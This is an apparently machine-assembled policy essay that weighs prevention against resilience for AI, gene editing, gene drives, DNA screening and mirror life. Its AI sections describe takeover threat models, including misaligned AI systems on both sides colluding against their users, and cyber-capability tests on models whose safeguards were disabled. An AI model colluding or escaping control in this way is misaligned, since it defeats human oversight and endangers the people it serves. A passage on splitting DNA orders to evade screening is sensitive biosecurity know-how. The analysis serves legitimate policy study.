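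They describe an intervention as more extraordinary, and in need of a stronger justification, the more of these features it has:

- It restricts an activity because of harm that people expect but nobody has yet demonstrated.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as the maker of a tool that a criminal misuses.
- It bypasses normal government, for example through an emergency order.

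Their examples of overreach include the US government's past attempts to restrict encryption software. The government opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software. Courts and officials later rolled back the restrictions, and online banking came to depend on encryption.

They add that programs for finding software flaws have outperformed people for years and that anyone could download them. Defenders used them better than attackers did, partly because they had fuller access to their own systems. This is encouraging, but these programs only find flaws and leave the attacker with a lot of skilled work, so the comparison is weaker for an AI model that can carry out the whole attack.

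In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. They call societal resilience the most neglected defence. If they are right about the pace of change, institutions will usually have time to adjust, although Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything.

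### The case for prevention

Resilience depends on trustworthy defenders, some of which will be AI systems. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies to an essay in which Kapoor and Narayanan called AI a "normal technology". The reply argues that there is no defence if the attacker's and the defender's AI are both misaligned, because the two systems might ignore the people they are supposed to serve and make a deal with each other.

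The reply is an analogy with espionage. An ordinary company can protect itself with good passwords and software updates because its spam filter is not working against it. An intelligence agency also has to make sure that its own officers are not working for the enemy, which a password policy cannot do. If AI systems become much more capable than people, governments' position will be closer to the intelligence agency's.

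Toner largely concedes the point. Her argument covers misuse by people, which societies have long experience of handling, and she is much less confident that adaptation would work against machines more capable than humans. She also thinks society would probably struggle if several new kinds of misuse arrived within a few years, along with some mix of economic disruption, geopolitical turmoil and a possible loss of control. She adds that even one kind of misuse could do huge damage if defenders had too little time to adapt.

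Some researchers think time is already very short. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers an AI takeover possible within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

Kapoor and Narayanan called catastrophic misalignment speculative because research may yet show that the true risk is zero. The AI Futures Project answers that people who are very uncertain about a danger should not act as if they knew they were safe. In early March 2020, nobody had proved that the new coronavirus would spread through other countries as it had through Wuhan, but a government that waited for proof lost the weeks when action would have been most useful. The example is a fair answer to anyone who demands certainty. However, past pandemics had given officials some idea of what the coronavirus could do, so the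 example does not show how much a government should give up to avoid a danger with no close precedent.

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the most direct form of prevention when they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and set up a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law. In November, Casar prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

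A ban of this kind is less extraordinary than it sounds, even by Kapoor and Narayanan's own test. It would restrict activity before anyone had demonstrated the worst harm, but Congress would have to pass it in the normal way. It would also restrict the people responsible, because when a model escapes its developer's control, no one else stands between the developer and the harm, as a criminal does in cases of misuse.

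The practical difficulties are greater. A law has to define superintelligence before anyone has built it. A broad list of precursor traits may forbid useful models that already exist, as Reason's title suggests, while a narrow list may let a company reach a dangerous level of capability without breaking the law. An American ban also would not bind Chinese developers. To deal with foreign rivals, *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that countries deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that tries. They would have to detect the project in time and keep the sabotage from starting a war.

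### How each side answers the other

The best argument against restriction is that it leaves most of the present danger in place. A ban on superintelligence would do nothing about models that can already break into company networks. More secure hospital software protects patients whether the attacker uses an American model, a Chinese one or no AI at all.

Supporters of restriction can answer that resilience is harder to achieve than it sounds. Kapoor and Narayanan write that it needs new laws, money, early warning and cooperation among many agencies, and that the US federal government is not known for doing these things well. A policy that depends on a slow government becoming fast may be no more realistic than a treaty. The AI Futures Project also doubts Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that nonproliferation reduces resilience. After an attack, a government can impose sanctions more quickly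 through a few large banks than through thousands of cryptocurrencies, and it may likewise be able to act more quickly through a few AI developers than through many.

On loss of control, Kapoor and Narayanan reply that nobody will give an AI system important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones, which would limit the damage a faulty system could do. The AI Futures Project considers this too optimistic because the least cautious users determine how quickly AI is adopted. It cites a 2024 study in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in one year. This increase shows that people can adopt AI much faster than their institutions write rules for it, although using AI to draft a contract is very different from giving it control of a court.

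Bernardi and colleagues suggest remedies for a gradual loss of control, such as having government agencies remove harmful AI decision-makers, much as competition authorities break up companies. This might work against an AI system that runs a company badly, but it would not work against one that the agencies could no longer overrule, so they would have to act early.

Restriction is more practical against loss of control than against misuse, at least at first. Toner notes that export controls cannot stop people from putting eight chips in a basement, but can much more realistically limit who builds a cluster of several hundred thousand. If only such clusters can produce a model capable of taking over, governments have few sites to watch. That advantage is temporary too, because taking over requires a fixed level of capability, which will become cheaper to reach once somebody has reached it.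 Restriction can therefore provide time to find out how to build such systems safely, but it cannot replace that knowledge.

### How long the buffer lasts

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can attack simulated company networks. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026), it reported that a model from Anthropic had become the first to take over a small, weakly defended network, a task AISI estimated would take people 20 hours. The later results in the table come from *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) and *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

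| Report | Model | Simulated network | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Small and weakly defended | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | A newer version of the same model | The same network | 6 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Hardened, with no planted way in | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | The same hardened network | 11 of 11 that finished |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | The same hardened network | 12 of 12 |

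The new OpenAI models beat AISI's hardened network the first time AISI tested them on it. AISI had spent five months building the network, and its chief executive had expected it to last much longer. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing to beat it, so cost will deter very few attackers.

These tests were easier than real attacks because nobody was defending the networks, and a setup error on the hardened network gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the results do not describe the versions the public can use. The April and December reports cover different networks, so their results do not give a growth rate. But a model that succeeds every time against a hardened network is plainly more dangerous than one that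 succeeds three times in ten against a weak network, and the two reports came less than eight months apart.

AISI has also had trouble forecasting this progress. In November 2025 it estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. New models then exceeded even the faster trend. Such errors make it harder to lengthen the buffer through forecasting, which would otherwise be the least disruptive way because nobody has to give up a useful model in the meantime.

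How long the buffer lasts depends on how far open-weight models trail the leading models. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap at a few months at most. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, which include the best open-weight ones. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so an open model with similar abilities could appear in December if the gap is three months, or between March and September 2027 if it is 6 to 12 months. These estimates are for general ability, and the gap in hacking may be different. Attackers may not have to wait for an open model if they can steal a closed one or get around its safeguards.

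The people who maintain widely used software can do a lot in that time. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too powerful for general release. It announced the model alongside Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to look for flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had gone on to issue fixes at record rates over the summer. In November, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that the Linux kernel, which runs much of the internet, had received more than a thousand fixes in a month.

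Nobody can say how many of these repairs are due to Project Glasswing, because other companies and researchers were also using AI to look for flaws. The number of repairs is also a poor measure of safety, because a repair doesn't protect a hospital until somebody installs it, and publishing the repair can alert attackers to the flaw. Kapoor and Narayanan call the project important but insufficient, since schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are still poorly defended.

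The first attacks support their concern. In early November, the NCSC had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws found. Three weeks later, it reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency attributed the low cost of these attacks largely to easily available hacking software, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. None of the weaknesses the attackers used were new.

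Restrictions on the newest models would probably have stopped few of those attacks. The known weaknesses had gone unfixed, in some cases presumably for years, so many organisations lacked staff or money rather than warning. An NCSC official also argues that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders. An attacker who crashes a stranger's computer loses little, but a hospital that lets an AI system change its software overnight may lose access to its patients' records.

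### Pacing as a middle course

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a federal law to slow AI development without stopping it. The law would have five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, independent evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and broader measures to pace the most advanced models. Under the speed limit, a company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

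Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, because AI has benefits and authoritarian states might build it first. Without waiting for a law, his company, Anthropic, delayed the start of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new leading model for capabilities research.

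Forecasters have tried to estimate how much time these measures would gain. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, so the agreement between the two is not independent evidence.

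| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | About 3.5 months | 126 days |
| 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | About 5 months | Not estimated |

Lifland gives only ranges for waits of 60 to 90 days, so the office-work figures in the last two rows assume that the shorter wait produces the shorter delay. Delays accumulate because each model starts helping with research later, which delays its successors. The total is less than 60 days per generation because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

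The six-week delay has much less effect. Lifland estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, though he suspects the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's researchers keep improving their methods during the delay, so most of the work that leads to dangerous capabilities continues.

Yet the delay weakens Anthropic's competitive position. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling it very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would give up half of it, while the rest of the world would gain less than a week. A rule that bound every developer could gain more time, and each would lose less of its position.

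The six weeks can still be useful. If Anthropic spends them protecting its computers, the next model will be harder to steal from the day it exists. The company can get the full benefit of that work even if dangerous capabilities arrive only two days later than they otherwise would. The estimate of 2 to 3 days measures how much longer everyone else has to prepare.

Critics doubt that pacing goes far enough. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the sensible choice is to stop. Slowing down helps only if the driver can locate the edge before reaching it. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants to pause immediately, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the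 talks failed, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China.

### What a delay has to be filled with

Amodei argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. Models could not yet act coherently on their own or deceive people to any great extent, so studying them would have taught researchers very little about preventing such behaviour. He thinks that researchers can now learn a great deal from existing models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day waiting period would delay superintelligence by only about four months. That delay is too short by Amodei's standard, unless the other measures lengthen it considerably.

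The value of a delay in preventing misuse depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose that 12,000 hospitals, schools and water companies have vulnerable networks, that engineers can secure 100 a week, and that attackers will get a powerful open model in 26 weeks. The engineers will have secured 2,600 networks by then. If every developer, including those that publish open models, slows down enough to add 18 weeks, they will have secured 4,400. Doubling the number of engineers instead would secure 5,200, and doing both would secure 8,800.

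Suppose that each unprotected network would suffer $1 million of damage once the model spread, and that society loses $100 million for every week it goes without the model's benefits. The 18-week delay costs $1.8 billion. With the original engineers, it prevents $1.8 billion of damage and breaks even. With twice as many, it prevents $3.6 billion. If nobody secures any networks during the delay, society loses $1.8 billion and still suffers the same attacks 18 weeks later.

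Slowing only the leading companies might shorten the time defenders have to prepare before open models catch up. If open models are nine months behind and the leaders slow down by four months while everyone else carries on, defenders get five months of early access instead of nine. The loss is smaller if the developers of open models learn from the leaders and slow down with them. For cyberattack, it is probably better to finish a powerful model and give defenders early access than to delay building it. Loss of control is different because the model may be dangerous to its developer before anyone else can use it.

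Extra time helps against biological misuse if governments use it to build disease surveillance, expand vaccine production and close gaps in the screening of DNA orders. A four-month delay would be too short to build a vaccine factory but could be long enough to stockpile masks. Most of this work would also help against natural diseases, so governments can fund it without first settling the dispute about AI.

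Alignment research is harder to plan than securing networks because nobody knows how much of it is enough. Adding engineers secures more networks at a fairly predictable rate, but doubling the number of alignment researchers may not halve the time they need to find an idea that works. A company can still end the delay when the model passes tests agreed in advance, like the triggers in its safety framework, instead of on a fixed date. Anthropic's promise of "at least" six weeks allows this, though its rivals will hope to catch up during the delay.

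## Gene editing: heritable changes, gene drives and dangerous organisms

CRISPR, the most widely used gene-editing tool, combines an enzyme that cuts DNA, usually Cas9, with a short guide molecule that leads the enzyme to a chosen place in the genome. When the cell repairs the cut, it may make small mistakes that can switch off a gene, or copy in a new sequence that a scientist has supplied. How widely the change can spread depends on which cells carry it. An edit to a patient's blood cells to treat sickle cell disease ends with that patient, and regulators can treat it much like any other medicine. A person who develops from an edited embryo can pass the change to children and grandchildren, none of whom agreed to it. Biologists design gene drives to spread a change through a wild population, so a release in one country can affect people in many others.

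### Editing embryos

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. Their father had HIV, and the edits were meant to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein the virus uses to enter cells. The girls gained little, because clinics could already keep a father from infecting his child by washing his sperm. The edits also did not reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people from HIV. A year later a court in Shenzhen sentenced the scientist to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

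In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on starting pregnancies with edited embryos, eggs or sperm. They suggested that governments rule it out for about five years while laboratory research continued. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it had given public notice, consulted other countries and found broad agreement at home. In May 2025 three organisations that represent researchers and companies in cell and gene therapy asked for a ten-year moratorium. Their members mostly edit body cells and would suffer if another scandal turned the public against gene editing, but they may still be right about the risks.

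Governments have not agreed on a global moratorium, but national laws have a similar effect in many countries. The bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed national policies in 2020 and found that 75 countries prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, a few with exceptions, and that none of the countries surveyed expressly permitted it. In the United States, Congress has barred the drug regulator from considering applications for this since 2015, through a clause renewed with the annual budget.

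Some companies hope to change this. Stein's *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (2026) reports that Origin Genomics, a New York start-up, is using cells to test a technology for repairing defective genes, and wants to prove that the benefits of editing embryos outweigh the risks. The technology is also improving. Cas9 can make an embryo lose large parts of a chromosome. The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) reports that researchers have turned to base editing, a newer technique that changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands.

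Heritable edits spread too slowly for protecting the human gene pool to be the main reason for a moratorium, though people sometimes defend one that way. Suppose clinics edit both copies of a gene in 1,000 embryos, and each of the resulting people has two children with an unedited partner. All 2,000 children inherit one edited copy. They pass it to about half of their own 4,000 children, and the number of carriers stays near 2,000 in later generations, while about 130 million babies are born in the world each year. A government that discovered a problem could stop further editing long before the change became common.

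But the problem might take a long time to discover. Parents and doctors would soon notice a serious birth defect, but a higher risk of cancer at fifty would appear only after many of the edited people had children of their own. Regulators would also need those people to accept decades of medical follow-up, which nobody can promise on an embryo's behalf. In the Chinese case, the public learned of the experiment only after the twins were born.

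A better argument for waiting is that the harm to each person would be permanent, while few families need editing to avoid a genetic disease. Couples who know they are at risk can have embryos tested and use an unaffected one. If both parents each carry one faulty copy of the gene for cystic fibrosis, about three embryos in four will be free of the disease. When every embryo would be affected, for example because both parents have the disease, editing is the only way to have a healthy child genetically related to both.

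Supporters of heritable editing expect the number of such families to grow. KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* points out that patients who receive gene-editing treatments can still pass their mutations to their children. Two people successfully treated for sickle cell disease would pass it to every child they had together. Doctors could treat each child, but the treatment costs about $2 million and includes chemotherapy. Embryo testing also doesn't help some couples who produce few embryos. If one parent has Huntington's disease, each embryo usually has a 50% chance of inheriting it, so a couple with two embryos has a one-in-four chance that both inherit it.

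The benefit would be far greater if editing could prevent common illnesses. In 2025 the geneticist Peter Visscher and colleagues calculated that changing a small number of DNA variants in an embryo could greatly lower the resulting person's risk of diseases such as Alzheimer's and heart disease. The calculation assumes that scientists know which variants cause the disease and what else those variants do, but they don't yet know this for most variants.

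A moratorium on pregnancies from edited embryos therefore seems reasonable while editing causes unintended damage, provided that laboratory research continues. It would be harder to defend once the technique was accurate. Because heritable changes spread slowly, a regulator could then license a few births for families with no alternative and watch the results, which it could not safely do with a fast-spreading hazard. Ending the pause after a fixed ten years is therefore a poor rule. The 2019 proposal at least attached conditions to what happened after its five years. One sensible condition would be that editing adds very little to the harm already caused by the several dozen new mutations every child is born with.

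### How a gene drive spreads

Most animals have two copies of each chromosome and pass on one of them at random, so a new gene on one copy reaches about half of the offspring. A CRISPR gene drive raises that share in four steps:

1. Biologists insert a package into one chromosome. It contains the genes for Cas9 and for a guide that matches the same place on the partner chromosome.
2. In the cells that will produce eggs or sperm, Cas9 cuts the partner chromosome at that place.
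3. The cell repairs the cut by copying the uncut chromosome, including the package.
4. Both chromosomes now carry the package, so almost all the eggs or sperm do too.

If the copying succeeds in a share *c* of these cells, a parent with one drive chromosome passes the drive to (1 + *c*) / 2 of its offspring. At 90% success, 95% of the offspring inherit the drive.

In an idealised population, copying always succeeds, animals mate at random and the drive has no effect on survival or fertility. If a share *q* of the relevant chromosomes carry the drive, the share in the next generation is

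*q*² + 2*q*(1 − *q*) = 2*q* − *q*².

The first term covers animals that inherit the drive from both parents. The second covers animals that inherit it from one parent, after which the drive converts their other chromosome. If the drive starts at 10% of the gene pool, its share reaches 19% after one generation, about 34% after two and about 97% after five. An ordinary gene with no effect on survival would stay at about 10%. Even starting from 0.1%, the drive would reach about 64% after ten generations. A small field trial could therefore spread a drive through much of the population.

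A drive can spread even if it harms the animals that carry it. When copying always succeeds, a rare drive keeps spreading as long as its carriers have more than half as many offspring as other animals, because all their offspring inherit it. In 2018, researchers at Imperial College London used this property to build a drive that makes female malaria mosquitoes sterile if they inherit it from both parents. It wiped out caged populations within 7 to 11 generations. Other researchers want to keep the mosquitoes alive but give them genes that block the malaria parasite.

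Malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024, most of them young children in Africa. If a gene drive could prevent a tenth of these deaths, each year of delay would mean about 61,000 more deaths, so the precautionary principle can be used to argue against a ban as easily as against a release. Nobody knows whether a drive would work that well. Mosquitoes can evolve resistance when a cell repairs the drive's cut imprecisely and leaves a sequence that the guide RNA no longer matches. Researchers also cannot learn from cage trials what would happen to the animals that eat mosquitoes or compete with them.

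### Testing in stages

The World Health Organization recommends moving from laboratory cages to confined field trials, then to staged open releases, with monitoring afterwards. This works for most modified insects, but a self-sustaining gene drive could spread widely from even a small outdoor release. Biologists have proposed designs that would limit this spread and allow testing to expand more gradually.

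| Design | Where it spreads | How it could end |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sustaining drive | Potentially through a whole species, even from a small release | Resistance, or the disappearance of the population |
| Split drive | Only where two separately inherited parts meet | One part is inherited normally and becomes rarer if it harms its carriers |
| Daisy-chain drive | For a limited number of generations, because each part drives the next but nothing drives the first | The parts drop out one after another |
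| Threshold drive | Only where it is already common, for example above half of the gene pool | People release enough wild insects to push it below the threshold |

Most of these designs have only been tried in laboratories or computer models. A self-limiting drive also needs repeated releases, which someone has to fund, whereas a self-sustaining one could protect remote villages that no health worker reaches. But a self-limiting trial can reveal ecological damage before it becomes permanent, so it makes sense to complete one before considering a self-sustaining release.

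Field work has moved more slowly than laboratory work. Target Malaria, an international research group, released sterile male mosquitoes without a gene drive in Burkina Faso in 2019. In August 2025 it released a second strain, also without a drive, and within two weeks the government suspended the project and ordered the mosquitoes destroyed. In Tanzania, researchers reported in December 2025 that mosquitoes they had modified in a secure laboratory suppressed malaria parasites taken from local children. The researchers had left out a part that the drive needs to spread by itself.

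The decision in Burkina Faso shows that a technically cautious plan can fail without political support. The suspended strain could not have spread through the country. The project had worked there for over a decade, but opponents could still present it as a foreign experiment on Africans. The trial offered no urgent benefit to weigh against that complaint, because it was only meant to gather data.

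Members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, which nearly every country except the United States has joined, chose conditions over a moratorium in 2018. They agreed to consider each gene drive release only after assessing it scientifically, putting measures in place to manage the risks and, where appropriate, seeking the consent of indigenous peoples and local communities. In 2024 they added voluntary guidance on assessing the risks. These decisions let each government approve releases on its own territory, but mosquitoes cross borders, so a self-sustaining drive released in one country will probably spread to neighbours that refused it. Regional approval would suit such a drive better, while countries could decide individually on a threshold drive that stays near its release site.

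### What a reversal drive could undo

Biologists have proposed releasing a second gene drive if the first causes harm. This reversal drive would cut out the first and copy itself in its place. It might also restore the function of a gene that the first drive had disabled. In cage experiments with malaria mosquitoes, a related method has stopped a drive from wiping out the population.

A reversal drive could not return the species to its original state, because the mosquitoes would carry the reversal drive instead. It might also fail to remove every copy of the first drive. In 2017 Michael Vella and colleagues modelled several such remedies and found that some could leave the original drive, its replacement and wild insects coexisting indefinitely. If the first drive had already eliminated a population, no insects would be left to carry the second. People could bring in insects from elsewhere,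 but that would not revive another species that had died out in the meantime.

Speed is also a problem. In the idealised example, a drive that starts on 10% of chromosomes is on more than 99% after six generations, which for mosquitoes is often less than a year. Biologists would therefore have to build and test the reversal drive before releasing the original. They should treat the reversal drive as a way to limit damage, and still require the same evidence as if no remedy existed.

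### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Most laboratories that need a particular piece of DNA order it from a company, which makes DNA synthesis a chokepoint. Checking orders and customers is also fairly cheap. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) assumes that checking a customer's legitimacy costs €100 per flagged order, and some companies estimate $20.

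| Place | State of the rules | Who they cover |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Binding policy, fully in force from October 2027 | Recipients of federal life-science funding, who must use approved suppliers |
| European Union | Mandatory screening, proposed in December 2025 | Suppliers and professional users |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance from October 2024 | All suppliers and users |
| New Zealand | Legal duties proposed in a gene technology bill | Suppliers |

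The American policy, issued on November 5, 2026, replaces a framework under which suppliers mostly certified their own compliance. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the new requirements. Suppliers must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the government will publish a list of suppliers that comply. Researchers who buy from other suppliers can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

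The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA inside the laboratory and could otherwise let users bypass the suppliers. New machines must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised. However, the policy does not apply to machines already in use and only encourages manufacturers to buy them back, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), which relays interviews from the journal *Science*. In those interviews, the biosecurity researcher Kevin Esvelt also worried that a buyer could split an order among several suppliers so that none saw the whole sequence.

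Companies and laboratories without federal money are exempt. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that they do 25% of American research on human pathogens. Suppliers that sell only to these customers have little reason to pay for screening, and they can undercut those that do. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes a June 2026 letter in which the heads of several AI companies, Nobel laureates and leading American DNA manufacturers asked Congress for a screening law. Manufacturers that screen would benefit from a law covering everybody, because competitors could no longer undercut them by not screening. Bills in both houses would do this. A law would also be harder for a later president to revoke than the current policy.

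Screening coverage is weaker still in much of the world. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. The share of orders screened is probably higher, since large suppliers are more likely to screen and some suppliers may screen without advertising it. But screening is also less reliable than it sounds. In one test, a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped the order. Twelve of those 36 belonged to an industry group whose members have promised to screen.

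RAND estimated the net benefit of three screening policies for Europe over ten years. Voluntary guidance would bring €193 million a year, a rule tied to EU research funding €1.1 billion, and a rule for the whole market €4.6 billion. The market-wide rule does best because a would-be attacker refused by one supplier can try another, and near-universal screening leaves few suppliers that don't screen. These figures suggest that the American policy, which works through funding, may miss most of the possible benefit. The amounts depend on guesses about how often rare biological disasters happen, so the ranking is more reliable than the amounts themselves. Sentinel Bio, a philanthropic funder, helped to pay for the study.

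Screening cannot be the only defence even if every supplier adopts it, because some dangerous microbes exist in nature and scientists can modify organisms without ordering long pieces of DNA. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, whom 王 quotes, calls screening one of many tools and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

### Mirror bacteria

Those preparations might do very little against a mirror bacterium. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Creating one would be synthetic biology, the construction of new biological systems, more than gene editing, because no series of edits can reverse the molecules an ordinary cell is made of.

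CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* recounts a warning that 38 scientists published in *Science* in December 2024 against creating mirror organisms, whose molecules have reversed shapes. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to notice or destroy a mirror organism. Viruses that normally kill bacteria could not reproduce in it, and predators might be unable to digest it. The organism could then spread through soil and water and infect people, animals and plants. Doctors might find drugs that worked in human patients, but nobody could treat every wild animal and crop.

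Some of the scientists who signed the warning had previously hoped to build mirror cells. Their change of mind is better evidence than an outsider's alarm because they gave up their own research goal. The signatories recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria or fund attempts to do so unless strong evidence shows that the danger is not real. Conferences in several countries followed in 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that scientists are still pushing to ban or heavily restrict the research.

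The danger remains theoretical. A mirror bacterium might not find enough food it can digest, and some parts of the immune system do not depend on recognising particular shapes. Glickstein (2026) estimates in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that the creation of mirror life is perhaps 10 to 30 years away. But prevention can be the right choice even when the probability of harm is quite low, if later defences would probably fail, as with a large asteroid.

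Preventing mirror bacteria also means giving up unusually little, since no industry depends on them and no patients are waiting for them. Mirror molecules are useful, especially in medicines that last longer because the body's enzymes don't easily break them down, but chemists can make these molecules without a living mirror cell.

The hard part of preventing mirror life is deciding which research to stop. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" with that title, yet finds that prevention is proving difficult. Banning only complete cells would let researchers develop nearly everything needed to build one, and a careless laboratory might then be able to take the last step, but a ban on all mirror biology would stop useful medicines. It would be more practical to restrict components that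 bring a self-reproducing cell much closer and have few other uses. Current DNA screening would not enforce such a restriction, because it looks for the sequences of known threats, and the mirror image of a harmless bacterium could still be dangerous.

### The Asilomar precedent

Biologists have paused their own research before. In July 1974 the American biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms: those that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and those that would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. Most biological research was unaffected. As far as anyone knows, researchers respected the pause.

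In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether and how the work should resume. They agreed to resume most of it, with stricter safety measures for experiments they judged riskier. For many experiments, these measures included using weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. They continued to hold back the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into rules for the research it funded.

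The pause had lasted less than a year, and researchers then tested the fears behind the rules that replaced it. They found that the weakened bacteria did not establish themselves in the human gut, and that viral DNA inside bacteria was far less infectious than the virus itself. As this evidence came in, the institutes began to relax the rules in the late 1970s, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt.

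The Asilomar agreement was easier to keep because few laboratories could do the work. Their leaders mostly knew one another, depended on the same public funders and would have had trouble publishing a forbidden experiment. But the Soviet Union was secretly expanding its biological weapons research in the same years, despite having signed the treaty that banned such weapons. The Asilomar meeting did not discuss weapons, and a voluntary agreement among scientists who publish their work could not have stopped a secret programme.

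Mirror biology today resembles recombinant DNA in 1974 more closely than the other technologies do. The relevant laboratories are few and identifiable, and the warning came from people with the skills to do the work. There are hundreds of DNA synthesis suppliers and thousands of fertility clinics, so an agreement among leading scientists would bind only a small part of either group. But mirror biologists may never get the kind of evidence that ended the restrictions on recombinant DNA. They can test how immune cells respond to separate mirror molecules, but somebody would have to build a whole mirror bacterium to find out how it spreads.

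## Quantum technology: replacing encryption before it can be broken

Replacing encryption is the main way to prepare for a large quantum computer. Much of the work has to be finished years before the machine exists, because spies can copy encrypted data now and decrypt it later.

### What the machine would break

When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers must agree on a secret key while strangers may be listening. They use public-key encryption, which relies on calculations that are easy in one direction and extremely slow in reverse. The RSA method relies on multiplication. Multiplying the primes 53 and 61 to get 3,233 is easy, but finding those two primes from 3,233 takes longer. Factoring the 617-digit numbers in RSA-2048, a common version, would take an ordinary computer far longer than anyone could wait, even with the best published methods. Elliptic-curve methods, which protect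 much of the web, rely on a different one-way problem.

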